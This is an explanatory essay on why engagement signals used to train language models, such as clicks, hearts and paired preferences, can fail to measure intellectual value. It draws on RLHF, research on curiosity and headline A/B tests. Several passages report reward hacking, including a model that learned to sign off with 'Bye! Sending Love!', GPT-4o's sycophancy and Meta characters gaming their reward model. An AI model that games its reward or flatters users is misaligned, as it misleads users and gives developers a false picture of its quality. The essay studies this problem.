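# Telling intellectual value from engagement in the feedback used to train language models

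## What is the difference between engagement and intellectual value, and which signals record either?

Developers train large language models to predict text using huge collections of writing, then adjust them with human feedback, such as choices between two answers, thumbs up or down, and records of how people use a chat service. Developers can tell from this feedback which answers people picked, liked or spent time on, but not necessarily whether those answers taught anyone anything, because people also click on, finish and praise text that teaches them nothing.

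Suppose someone asks how coral reefs form. One answer calls the reef the work of a builder smaller than a fingernail, promises a secret that astonished the first divers, and mentions that surgeons have used coral to mend human bone, but never explains how reefs form. The other answer explains the process plainly. A coral larva settles on rock and turns into a polyp, a small soft animal. Algae in its tissue feed it sugars they make using sunlight. The polyp lays down a limestone skeleton and buds off copies of itself, and new skeletons grow on top of old ones.

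A reader might click on the first answer to learn the secret, or on the second to learn the mechanism. Three minutes on the page could mean that the reader was studying the mechanism or looking for an explanation that the answer never gives. A reader could give a thumbs-up because they enjoyed the answer or because they now understand the reef, and the log would record the same thumbs-up in either case.

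*Mitigating the seductive details effect by topic and irrelevance signals* (Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 45 students read a 461-word text on reef formation and 49 others read the same text with five interesting but irrelevant passages added on the uses of coral. The extra passages raised average interest from 37.9 to 42.5 on a scale from 8 to 56, and reading time from 160 to 251 seconds. The average score on six questions that required students to reason from the text fell from 2.90 to 1.82. The longer reading time is weak evidence that students were more absorbed, because the additions made the text some 40 to 60 per cent longer and reading time rose by 57 per cent. A system that ranked texts by reading time would still have put the longer text first, despite its readers' lower scores.

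Students' interest did not cause the lower scores. More interested students tended to score higher, and when a third group read the same digressions in grey boxes, with a note that the boxes concerned a separate topic, interest stayed at 41.7 and the score recovered to 2.96. That recovery needs replication, but the harm from digressions has been documented for longer. *Inconsistent seduction*, a paper on flaws in this line of research, describes an early study in which 93 per cent of people who read a plain text reported all its main ideas, compared with 43 per cent of those whose text had digressions.

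### Four things that can come apart

Engagement is observable use or reaction, such as clicking, reading on, replying, voting or returning. Designers of recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos to show, often include an assumption of value in the term. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) reserves it for behaviours in normal use that people believe go along with value to the user, the platform or someone else. That belief is in dispute here, so the definition should leave it out.

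Satisfaction is the reader's report that they were well served. Felt learning is the reader's impression that they learned. Intellectual value is a lasting gain in the reader's true beliefs, understanding or ability to reason about something that matters.

People often engage without satisfaction. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives the examples of a reply written in anger and an addictive video watched out of temptation. It is just as common for people to be satisfied after barely engaging, as when someone asks for the boiling point of ethanol, reads one line and leaves. Engagement also differs from felt learning, since a reader can spend hours on celebrity gossip and readily admit to having learned nothing. The gripping reef answer shows that engagement differs from intellectual value too.

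Satisfaction is also distinct from engagement and intellectual value. A person who gets a well-drafted letter of complaint from a chatbot may be delighted with it but have no sense of having learned anything. Another may be grateful for a confident answer about combining two medicines but end up worse informed, because the answer is wrong and they never find out.

The last pair, felt learning and intellectual value, is the hardest for readers to tell apart in their own case. A reader may feel they understand a smooth account of reefs but be unable to say the next day why reefs need light. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* notes that people often think they understand something they gravely misunderstand. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of research on memory and motor skills, finds that learners often mistake their performance during practice for a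 guide to what they will retain.

### The parts of intellectual value

Intellectual value is hard to test as a whole, but it has at least five parts that someone could check separately, some more easily than others.

The first test of intellectual value is truth, which can be checked against reliable sources. But requiring every sentence to be accurate is too strict, because a good simplification should pass. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that scientists understand the world better by using idealised models they know to be false.

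Whether information is new depends on the reader as much as on the text. A marine biologist would learn nothing new from the plain reef answer. To check what students already knew, Wesenberg and colleagues asked them to name the steps of reef formation before reading the text. The students averaged 0.12 points out of 13, so nearly everything they got right afterwards came from the text.

Intellectual value also depends on importance. William Alston, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, takes the goal of inquiry to be true rather than false beliefs about "matters of interest and importance". That excludes trivial truths, such as how often the letter y falls in the seventeenth space of a line in the encyclopedia's own article. No test can settle whether something is important, so somebody has to judge it. Alston's phrase groups interest with importance, but they need to be separated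 here because the part of a text that interests a reader may be the part that is unimportant.

The remaining parts are retention and transfer, the psychologists' term for using what was learned on new problems. *Learning versus performance* defines long-term learning by these two and describes performance during instruction as an unreliable measure of it. In the reef experiment, one transfer question was why living in light-flooded water matters for a coral's energy supply. Retention and transfer can diverge. The digressions clearly lowered transfer, but the drop in the average retention score, from 15.0 to 12.8 out of 31, was not statistically significant. Students took both tests within minutes of reading, so neither test measured what they still knew a week later.

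Entertainment still has value. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* counts it among the things that contribute to well-being, and a person who asks for a ghost story wants suspense rather than a lesson. Some products are made to entertain. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with engagement as the stated goal. For such a product, it is reasonable to record who kept chatting. But a developer who uses the same record to judge explanations will credit gripping answers as if they were instructive.

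### How feedback trains a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, described in Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It begins with preference data. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.

The developer then fits a reward model to many such choices. This is usually a second language model, altered so that it puts out a single number, a score, for any question and answer. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

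P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Suppose 100 people compare the two reef answers and 80 choose the gripping one. The formula gives that answer an 80% chance of being chosen when it scores 1.39 higher than the other, since exp(−1.39) is about 0.25 and 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Scores of 1.39 and 0 fit as well as 11.39 and 10 because only the difference matters, as Lambert notes.

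This calculation doesn't account for why people chose an answer. The difference is 1.39 whether the 80 people chose it out of curiosity about the secret or because it taught them more. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies the RLHF Book, describes preferences as having many dimensions, "squashed into one number".

In the last stage, the language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

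A reward model can also be trained without paired comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one at Meta to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand, mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often to say goodbye. The team combined the predicted chance of a heart with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than a version trained without the heart score.

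### What each signal records

Any trace users leave could enter training this way. The table lists the main traces, the event each one directly records, and another explanation that the record alone cannot rule out.

| Signal | What it directly records | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Someone opened a link after seeing its title or preview | The title promised more than the page held |
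| Dwell time | The time between opening a page and leaving it | Slow reading, confusion, a phone call |
| Continued chat | The user sent another message, within ten minutes in Meta's version | The first answer failed |
| Return visit | The same person used the service again within a set period | Habit, or lack of an alternative |
| Thumb or heart | Someone pressed a button on one reply | Politeness at the end of a chat |
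| Paired comparison | Which of two answers a person chose | Length, tone, flattery |
| Vote | How many of those who voted approved | Agreement with the writer's side |
| Remark in a conversation | What the user wrote next: thanks, a correction, the same question again | A change of mind about what to ask |

Every signal in the table measures engagement, and none tests what the reader knows. Thumbs ratings and thanks come close to measuring satisfaction, because the user means them as a judgment. Measuring satisfaction directly requires asking the user, as Facebook did in its survey on whether a post was worth the user's time.

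Two signals can agree and still both record engagement rather than intellectual value. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they took them to reflect long-term satisfaction. As evidence, they reported that a ten-point rise in a new user's share of hearts on the first day went with 8 per cent higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14. This links a reaction to a return visit, and both are forms of engagement. Votes and similar reactions on public sites raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) uses engagement with real online answers as the standard of comparison for answers written by models.

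Users' remarks carry the most detail, since a user who objects often names the fault. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations with chatbots and found 101 remarks that gave feedback. In 37 cases the user repeated or rephrased the request, in 31 pointed out an error (18 times with a correction), in 24 asked for clarification, and in only 9 expressed approval. When they had a language model search a much larger collection, it returned about 15 negative remarks for each positive one, though fewer than half of the remarks it identified in the hand-checked sample matched the human reading. Requests for clarification are hard to interpret as evidence of learning. "Why do they need light?" may show that the answer left something out, or that it worked and the reader is now thinking.

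Researchers disagree about how well models can learn from users' remarks. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of these remarks helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that models fix the faults users point out significantly more often when they see the remark, and that the AI judges used in such evaluations frequently miss the improvement. Either way, users can only object to faults they notice, so a reader who is grateful for a wrong medical answer won't remark on the error.

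### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it more precisely as a reward that correlates with the true one across the behaviour of some starting system. Among a model's ordinary answers, those that people like may well be more informative. The condition about the starting system matters because training then pushes the model towards answers unlike its ordinary ones, where nobody has checked that the correlation holds.

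Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic alone scores 1 and delivers 1, while a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0 and delivers 2. The paper calls a proxy hackable if there are any two ways of behaving that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, no such reversal is possible, even though the kitchen still goes unrewarded. An incomplete proxy can therefore be unhackable, but it rarely is. The paper proves that when every possible way of behaving is allowed, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable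 only if the proxy or the true goal is trivial. This standard is strict because a proxy counts as hackable whenever a reversal exists, even if training would never find it.

Training sometimes raises a model's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Han and colleagues trained a model to earn heart reactions, and when they pushed it too far, it began closing its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" A related failure, flattery, spoiled OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Nie and colleagues report that the reward model for Meta's chat characters scored the twelfth version's replies higher in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, but emoji use surged and actual engagement fell. Meta wanted engagement itself, so the failure took only one substitution, the score for engagement. A developer who wants readers to learn makes a second substitution by using engagement as a measure of learning.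 Nie and colleagues responded by capping later versions' win rates at 65 per cent, which they could do because live tests had shown where engagement began to suffer. Developers have no such warning for learning, because none of these signals would record its decline.

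## Why do people seek information that does them no good?

Clicks and continued reading are an unreliable guide to learning because people also seek information that doesn't benefit them. They follow celebrity gossip, wait for the answers to trivia questions and, in experiments, risk electric shocks to find out things they will never use. Psychologists disagree about why they do this, and in particular about how closely curiosity depends on the value of the information.

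### Curiosity as a felt lack

*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a form of deprivation that begins when a person notices a gap in their knowledge. Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity is intense, brief and linked to impulsive behaviour, and why satisfying it is often disappointing. These features make more sense if a curious person is trying to relieve discomfort than if they are pursuing something they expect to enjoy.

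An information gap is a question that a person is aware of but cannot yet answer with certainty. Awareness matters because people aren't bothered by facts they have never thought about. Someone who knows almost nothing about a subject may not see what is missing, and someone who knows nearly all of it has little left to find out. The theory predicts that people between these extremes are the most curious.

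Russell Golman and Loewenstein later put the idea into a utility function, a formula for how well off a person is. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, used it to predict when people will look for information and when they will avoid it. In a compact form, it is

U = M + Σᵢ wᵢ (Vᵢ − Hᵢ).

M is the expected material payoff, such as money or health. The sum runs over the questions the person is aware of, and wᵢ is the attention they give to question i. Vᵢ is the expected valence of the answer, meaning the average of how pleasant or painful each possible answer would be to believe, weighted by probability. Hᵢ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the person is sure of the answer and ln n when n answers are equally likely. Uncertainty about a question makes a person worse off in proportion to the attention they give that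 question.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a headline raises a question with four equally likely answers, none of them pleasant or painful. At attention 1, the open question makes the reader worse off by ln 4 = 1.39. Clicking takes time and effort, a loss of 0.3, and learning the answer removes the 1.39.

| What happens | Reader's utility, compared with never seeing the headline |
|---|---|
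| The reader does not click | −1.39 |
| The reader clicks and gets an answer of no further use | −0.3 |
| The reader clicks and gets an answer with a material benefit of 2 | +1.7 |
| The reader clicks and the article never gives the answer | −1.69 |

A log would record the same click whether the reader ended up 0.3 worse off or 1.7 better off. Once the reader has seen the headline, clicking is the better choice even if the answer is useless, because the alternative is to stay at −1.39. The harm came from the headline, which the reader had no choice about seeing.

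The reader clicks on a useless answer whenever attention exceeds 0.3/1.39, or about 0.22. A writer can therefore get more clicks by making a question harder to ignore, without improving the article. Clickbait headlines do this by opening an information gap, but the article tells the reader nothing useful.

Golman and colleagues tested the role of attention with 838 online workers, who could earn a $2 bonus by solving three picture puzzles. Only 20 per cent of people had solved the last puzzle in a trial run. Workers who failed it learned that they had lost the bonus before they could ask to see the answer. To see it, they had to click "yes" ten times, without knowing how many clicks it would take. For some workers the other two puzzles were easy, so the last one had usually decided the bonus. For others all three were hard. Workers made more effort to see the answer when the last puzzle had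 decided the bonus, although the answer could no longer earn them anything. In a smaller experiment, people wanted the answer more just after failing the puzzle than a day later, which fits Loewenstein's observation that curiosity is brief.

The formula can also explain why people avoid information that would help them. Learning an answer draws attention to it, so a person who expects a painful answer may prefer not to look. Some people turn down free medical tests, and participants in another of the experiments were less eager to see their test scores when they expected bad news. A missing click is therefore ambiguous too, since a reader may skip an article because its subject matters to them and frightens them.

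### What people give up in order to know

Much of the evidence on curiosity comes from trivia questions. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (Frede, Bardach and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, by Kang and colleagues (2009). Participants saw 40 questions, such as which instrument was meant to sound like a human singing (the violin). They rated how confident they were that they knew each answer and how curious they were to see it. Curiosity was highest at moderate confidence and lower at both ends, forming an inverted U. Participants were also more willing to spend time or tokens on answers they were more curious about.

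Several groups have replicated the inverted U, but it does not appear everywhere. In *The seductive lure of curiosity*, FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama (2020) call the evidence on the size of the gap very inconsistent. Some studies find that people are most curious when they feel close to an answer, and others find that they are most curious when they know very little.

People will also risk pain to satisfy their curiosity. In experiments by Hsee and Ruan (2016), which FitzGibbon and colleagues summarise, participants could click joke pens, knowing that some gave a small electric shock. They were more likely to click when they didn't know which pens gave shocks. Hsee and Ruan found the same with the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard and with unpleasant pictures of insects.

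The shocks were small, so participants may not have minded them much. A study by FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama is harder to explain this way. Their participants played a gambling game and could then find out how much more they might have won. They spent time, effort and even money to get this information, which had no future use and left them feeling worse than if they had not looked.

FitzGibbon and colleagues explain such choices by incentive salience, the pull of a reward, which can be strong even when the reward gives no pleasure. The term comes from research on food and drugs. Researchers call the pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", and they use the difference to explain why people with an addiction pursue a drug they no longer enjoy. On this account, a person seeking information judges what an answer is worth to them and separately feels an urge to have it now.

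Some evidence supports the idea that people have an urge for information that is separate from their judgment of its worth. Kruger and Evans found that people were more willing to seek unpleasant information if they would get it immediately. In a brain-imaging study by Lau and colleagues, participants decided whether to risk a shock for food, for the answer to a trivia question or for the secret of a magic trick. Accepting the risk was associated with activity in some of the same reward-related regions for food and for information. But FitzGibbon and colleagues acknowledge that activity in these regions during curiosity could also reflect a judgment that the answer is worth having. Hunger makes people want food more without changing what they think it is worth, and FitzGibbon and colleagues have not identified anything that does the same for information. Their best candidate is uncertainty,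 but it also affects how much people think the information is worth.

Information also differs from food in that eating ends hunger, while an answer can raise a new question and keep the person looking, whether they are working through a proof or following a celebrity divorce.

### Curiosity and memory

The urge to know could still help people learn if they remember more when they are curious. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* describes an experiment by Gruber and colleagues (2014) in which participants read trivia questions and saw a picture of a face while they waited for each answer. They remembered more of the answers they had been curious about, both soon afterwards and after a delay. They also remembered more of the faces they had seen while curious, although the faces were unrelated to the questions.

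Curiosity can have a large effect on memory for answers. In *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation*, participants who had known none of the answers beforehand recalled 63 per cent of those they had been more curious about and 40 per cent of the others. Padulo, Marascia and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity Killed the Cat but Not Memory*, found that both younger and older adults remembered answers and faces better when they were more curious. *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory* reports that the benefit for faces depended on when the face appeared after the question.

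Curiosity seems to help people remember whatever they meet while curious, even a stranger's face shown after a question about snakes, though the question doesn't make the face worth remembering. A gripping opening could therefore help a reader remember either an explanation or a digression. Trivia experiments also show only that people retain facts, not that the facts were worth knowing.

How well an answer satisfies curiosity also affects how well people remember it. Marvin and Shohamy (2016), in *Curiosity and Reward*, gave participants 69 trivia questions, such as which poisonous snake smells like freshly cut cucumbers. Participants could skip a question or wait 10 to 30 seconds for its answer. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how curious they had been and how satisfied they were with the answer. About a week later, the 65 people in the memory analysis recalled on average 74.9 per cent of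 the answers they had waited for.

In Marvin and Shohamy's statistical model, each point of curiosity multiplied the odds of recall by 1.26, and each point by which satisfaction exceeded curiosity multiplied them by 1.19. If satisfaction stays the same, an extra point of curiosity also reduces that excess by one point, so it multiplies the odds by only about 1.06 (1.26/1.19). An extra point of satisfaction, with curiosity unchanged, multiplies them by 1.19. On these figures, a satisfying answer mattered more for memory than an intriguing question.

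The comparison is somewhat biased against curiosity. People rated their curiosity after seeing the answers, which may have changed how curious they remembered being, and the analysis left out questions whose answers they hadn't cared enough to wait for.

### Curiosity as a search for useful knowledge

Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, start from what curiosity is for. They imagine a person who will meet some things again and will gain something each time by responding correctly. The person cannot learn everything, so they should learn whatever adds most to their expected success. Dubey and Griffiths propose that curiosity is the mechanism by which people approximate this behaviour. Their formula is

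curiosity about item k ≈ γₖ pₖ (1 − cₖ),

where pₖ is the chance of meeting the item again, cₖ is the person's confidence that they already know the right response, and γₖ is how quickly they can learn it.

When every item is equally likely to come up again and equally easy to learn, curiosity falls as confidence rises, so people should be most curious about what they know least about. If familiar things are more likely to come up again, curiosity peaks for things that are moderately familiar, because people have little use for what they have rarely encountered and little left to learn about what they encounter constantly. Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco who has no interest in the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya, until they have to move there for a job.

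They tested this with Kang and colleagues' 40 questions. Participants rated their confidence and curiosity, then learned that a quiz at the end would cover ten of the questions and pay 8 cents for each correct answer. One group was told that the quiz would favour questions they had been confident about, and the other that its questions would be chosen at random. Participants then went through the 40 questions again and could reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds. The analysis covered 253 people.

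In both groups, the first ratings, made before anyone knew how the quiz would work, peaked at moderate confidence, though this inverted U was weak (a correlation of about 0.2). In the second round, people in the first group mostly revealed answers they were moderately confident about, while people in the random group revealed more answers the less confident they were. In another experiment, people practised the hardest of three games most when they knew it had an 80 per cent chance of being the one that could earn them a bonus.

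These results show that what people look up depends on what they expect to need. They are weaker evidence about curiosity, because someone who reveals an answer before a paid quiz may just be studying. Dubey and Griffiths accept this overlap between studying and curiosity, since they define curiosity as information-seeking whatever the motive. But Golman and colleagues' theory can explain the same behaviour without changing its account of curiosity, because it treats practical usefulness as a separate reason to want information.

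An experiment without a paid quiz gives the rational account some support. In *Quantifying Curiosity*, Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo had 101 people watch miners dig for gold, which a bandit sometimes stole. After each of 50 digs, participants rated how curious they were about whether the bandit had struck. The researchers calculated how surprising each outcome was, how much uncertainty it left and how much a participant could expect to learn from the answer. These measures explained 33 per cent of the variation in curiosity ratings, and expected learning accounted for nearly all of that (32.5 per cent). But part of the expected learning measure was mathematically identical to uncertainty about the bandit, so the experiment could not fully separate the two. Participants also had no use for what they learned, so the experiment tested expected learning rather than usefulness.

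The rational account is hardest to apply when people seek information they know is useless. Dubey and Griffiths reply that people have to estimate usefulness from cues, and the cues can mislead. If somebody in a person's own circle were murdered, knowing who did it would be very valuable, and a detective drama resembles that situation closely enough to trigger the same drive to find out. They call British detective shows "the donuts of curiosity", because doughnuts exploit a taste for sugar and fat that once helped people survive. The puzzle that had decided the bonus might trigger the same drive, because it had mattered a moment earlier.

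This reply makes the theory hard to refute, since a misleading cue could explain almost any useless curiosity. Dubey and Griffiths acknowledge that they don't explain why not knowing feels like a deprivation. Loewenstein's theory describes that feeling and the role of attention better, while theirs gives a reason for people to have the urge at all. The two are compatible if curiosity evolved to find useful knowledge and works by making people uncomfortable when they notice a gap in what they know. Under either theory, a writer who gives the right cues can produce the urge without supplying anything useful.

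### Showing readers what they do not know

Opening a gap can also help readers learn. Frede and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments with 501 and 511 people recruited online. Participants answered 18 multiple-choice questions about elephant conservation in Botswana, three for each of six short chapters. They then chose whether to read or skip each chapter, which contained the answers to its three questions, and took the same test again.

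Before each choice, half the participants saw a bar and a message showing their knowledge of that chapter's topic as 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, based on their first test. The control group saw only the topic. In the second experiment, the researchers also told everyone before the reading that they would take the test again.

The table gives the odds of reading a chapter among people who saw their score, divided by the odds in the control group. It also shows how many more points they gained between the two tests, out of three per chapter. Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

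| Score on first test | Odds ratio for reading, experiment 1 | Extra points gained, experiment 1 | Odds ratio for reading, experiment 2 | Extra points gained, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.35 | 0.47 | 2.50 (n.s.) | 0.39 |
| 33% | 3.18 | 0.10 (n.s.) | 8.33 | 0.56 |
| 67% | 1.19 (n.s.) | 0.08 (n.s.) | 3.67 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.23 | 0.06 (n.s.) | 0.21 | 0.11 (n.s.) |

If a control participant had a 50 per cent chance of reading a chapter, an odds ratio of 3.18 would raise that chance to 76 per cent, and an odds ratio of 8.33 would raise it to 89 per cent. The clearest results, found in both experiments, are that people who saw that they knew 33 per cent of a topic read more, and people who saw that they knew 100 per cent read less.

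Several predictions failed. Frede and colleagues had expected more reading at 67 per cent in both experiments but found it only in the second. They had also expected that announcing the test would make people most eager to read about topics on which they had scored zero, as Dubey and Griffiths' theory suggests, but reading peaked at 33 per cent. The zero scores are poor evidence for or against this prediction, because there were only 50 reading decisions at that score in the first experiment and 63 in the second. Some people who scored 33 per cent had also probably guessed their one correct answer, since each question had only four options.

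Another reason to treat the odds ratios with caution is that seeing the scores affected who was excluded from the analysis. As planned, the researchers excluded everyone who read all six chapters or none, which left 235 and 229 people. In the first experiment, 40 per cent of the control group read everything, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw their scores. Excluding a larger share of the keen readers from the control group makes the rest of that group look less willing to read, which could exaggerate the effect at moderate gaps. Frede and colleagues report that the main findings of the first experiment held when they included everyone, so the effect is probably real but may be smaller than the table shows.

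People in the first experiment read more at 33 per cent, without a clear gain in knowledge. This doesn't show that the extra reading was wasted, because the gain it would produce is too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. An odds ratio of 3.18 means that the chance of reading rose by at most 28 percentage points, and people at 33 per cent who read a chapter gained 0.64 points more than those who skipped it. The extra reading would therefore add at most about 0.18 points on average.

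In the second experiment the same calculation gives at most 0.37 points, but people who saw their scores gained 0.56 more than the controls. Perhaps they read more carefully because they knew both their weak spots and that a test was coming. They did not spend significantly longer on the chapters they read, so reading time would not have revealed the difference.

The gains are modest evidence of intellectual value. Participants answered the same questions twice in a session of about 13 minutes on a single topic. The experiments did not test whether they remembered anything later or could use it on a new problem. Taking the first test may also have made both groups more curious than ordinary readers would be. Even so, the second experiment shows that pointing out what people don't know can direct them to that information and leave them knowing more.

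The method worked because the gaps were real and the chapters filled them. But participants chose whether to read each chapter before they saw it. If the first chapter they were offered had contained only elephant anecdotes, the same people would have chosen to read it, and a record of their choices would have looked just as encouraging.

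## What do headline experiments show about clicks?

News sites often write several headlines for one article and show each to a different random group of visitors. This experiment, called an A/B test, isolates the effect of the wording on clicks, because every headline leads to the same article and visitors cannot read it until they click.

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reproduces a test of headlines for an article about gas drilling in New York. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" drew 15 clicks from 2,675 viewers, or 0.56 per cent. A headline that called Yoko Ono "the only thing standing between New York and catastrophic gas fracking" drew 34 from 2,734, or 1.24 per cent. Readers could learn the same things from the article under either headline. Someone comparing the click rates of two different articles could easily mistake a gap of this size for a difference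 in quality.

A more attractive headline can still do some good. If an article is worth reading, doubling its readership may double what the public learns from it.

### The Upworthy archive

The New York test comes from Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012 to bring "stuff that matters" to large audiences, and soon notorious for clickbait. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) released the 32,487 tests the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests covered 150,817 combinations of headline and image, which Upworthy showed 538 million times for 8.2 million clicks.

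The site ran one test at a time. When a browser requested a page, the software inserted one of the combinations at random. Editors watched the counts, stopped the test when they were satisfied and usually published the winner. The archive omits the images but labels them, so researchers can compare headlines that appeared with the same image.

For each combination, the archive gives the number of browser sessions that received it and the number that clicked. It doesn't record how long those readers stayed or what they learned. About 1.5 per cent of showings led to a click. Some of the other visitors never scrolled far enough to see the headline. The rest read only the headline, and the click rate doesn't measure what they learned from it. They learned something if it stated the main fact, but were left with an open question at most if it didn't.

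Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, warn that 7,004 of the archive's tests, 22 per cent of the total, were probably not randomised. Between June 2013 and January 2014, a cache seems to have sent out one version at a time, so rival headlines may have reached different audiences. Three of the studies discussed below appeared before this warning. The fault probably added noise to their results more than it biased them, since a cache would not favour gloomy or simple headlines, but the small effects they report are less precise than they appear.

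### When vagueness helps and when it hurts

Publishers borrowed the term "curiosity gap" from psychology for headlines that hold back what the article says. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, list nine earlier findings on these headlines, of which two favoured them, three went against them and four showed no clear difference. They suspected that the results conflicted because researchers had sorted headlines into two kinds, although headlines vary by degree in how much they reveal. If curiosity is strongest at a moderate information gap, holding something back should help some headlines and hurt others.

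To test this, they scored each headline for concreteness, using a list of about 40,000 English words and phrases that people had already rated. On that list, "idea" scores 1.62, "sound" 3.7 and "tomato" 5. They also gave a 5 to names of people, places and organisations. Their program removes common filler words but keeps words such as "this" and "they", which headline writers use to avoid naming things, and then averages the ratings of the remaining words. When 176 people rated 320 of the headlines, their average ratings correlated with the program's scores at 0.61.

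The main analysis covered 8,977 tests with 35,910 headlines. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias seem to have left out the faulty period, because they started with 17,867 tests where earlier studies of the same part of the archive had over 22,000. Their fitted model gives the effect of concreteness as

effect = 0.168 − 0.058m,

where m is the average concreteness of all the headlines in a test. The effect is the change in the log-odds of a click when a headline is two standard deviations more concrete. At click rates this low, a change of 0.05 means about 5 per cent more clicks.

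Greater concreteness raises clicks when m is below 2.9 and lowers them when m is above it. In the vaguest test, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91 per cent for a more concrete headline and 0.86 per cent for a less concrete one. In the most concrete test, it predicts 1.06 per cent for the more concrete headline and 1.17 per cent for the less concrete one. The effect was significant only where m was below 2.58 (8.7 per cent of tests) or above 3.06 (50.9 per cent). Upworthy's readers may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines, so the balance might differ on other sites.

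Each visitor saw only one headline, so visitors could not compare the versions. The versions' average concreteness matters because it indicates how much they all revealed. When the versions were generally vague, a more concrete one probably gave readers enough information to become curious, and when they were generally concrete, a vaguer one left readers something to find out.

This explanation fits the results, but the study did not measure anyone's knowledge or curiosity. Concreteness is also an imperfect measure of information, because it reflects how easily people can picture the words. For example, "Inflation fell because interest rates rose" would score low even though it states its whole finding. In some tests, concreteness also had a far larger effect than the formula can explain. The standard deviation of the effect across tests was 0.37, about four times the largest effect the formula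 predicts.

### Simple words and negative words

Simpler headlines also attract slightly more clicks. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, analysed 7,371 tests that *The Washington Post* ran in 2021 and 2022. They scored headlines for simplicity, using the share of common words, readability, informality of style and length. They then correlated the difference in simplicity between each test's simplest and most complex headlines with the difference in click rate. The correlation was 0.055 for the *Post* and 0.022 in 22,664 Upworthy tests, so simplicity accounted for about 0.3 and 0.05 per cent of the variation in click-rate differences (the squared correlations).

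Shulman and colleagues reply that small effects matter on a large site. If 70 million visitors a month read three stories each, raising the click rate from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent would add more than 200,000 reads.

They also ran an experiment in which 524 people read ten headlines and chose one to read further. One group saw simple versions of some headlines, and the other saw complex versions. In the first group, 69 per cent chose one of these headlines, compared with 44 per cent in the second. People who saw the simple versions were also better at recognising phrases from them a few minutes later. Simplicity may therefore add to both appeal and value, since a reader who takes in a headline more easily is more likely to learn from it. However, the experiment tested only memory for phrases, not understanding of the stories.

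The evidence on negative words comes from Upworthy alone. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used a dictionary to count positive and negative words in the headlines from 12,448 tests. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These are relative changes, so at the average click rate of 1.39 per cent, one more negative word adds about three clicks per 10,000 viewers.

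Robertson and colleagues expected angry, fearful and sad words all to attract clicks. Sad words did, but fearful words reduced clicks and angry words had no clear effect. Earlier research had linked fear and anger to what people share online. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because sharing is public and clicking is private. If so, the wording that increases one form of engagement with a news story can differ from the wording that increases another.

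Differences between individual headlines are much larger than these averages. One test compared four headlines for a story about a girl's answers to questions about cartoons. All four contained a negative word, yet their click rates ranged from 0.66 to 1.10 per cent.

The winner is therefore hard to predict from general features of the wording. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the winners of 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines from emotional words, pronouns, articles, length and readability. Their model was right 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Headlines with negative words, "I" or "she" were more likely to win. Readability had no significant effect, so the evidence for simplicity comes mainly from the *Post*'s tests. Professional writers did no better than chance when Shulman and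 colleagues asked them to pick the winners of six *Post* tests.

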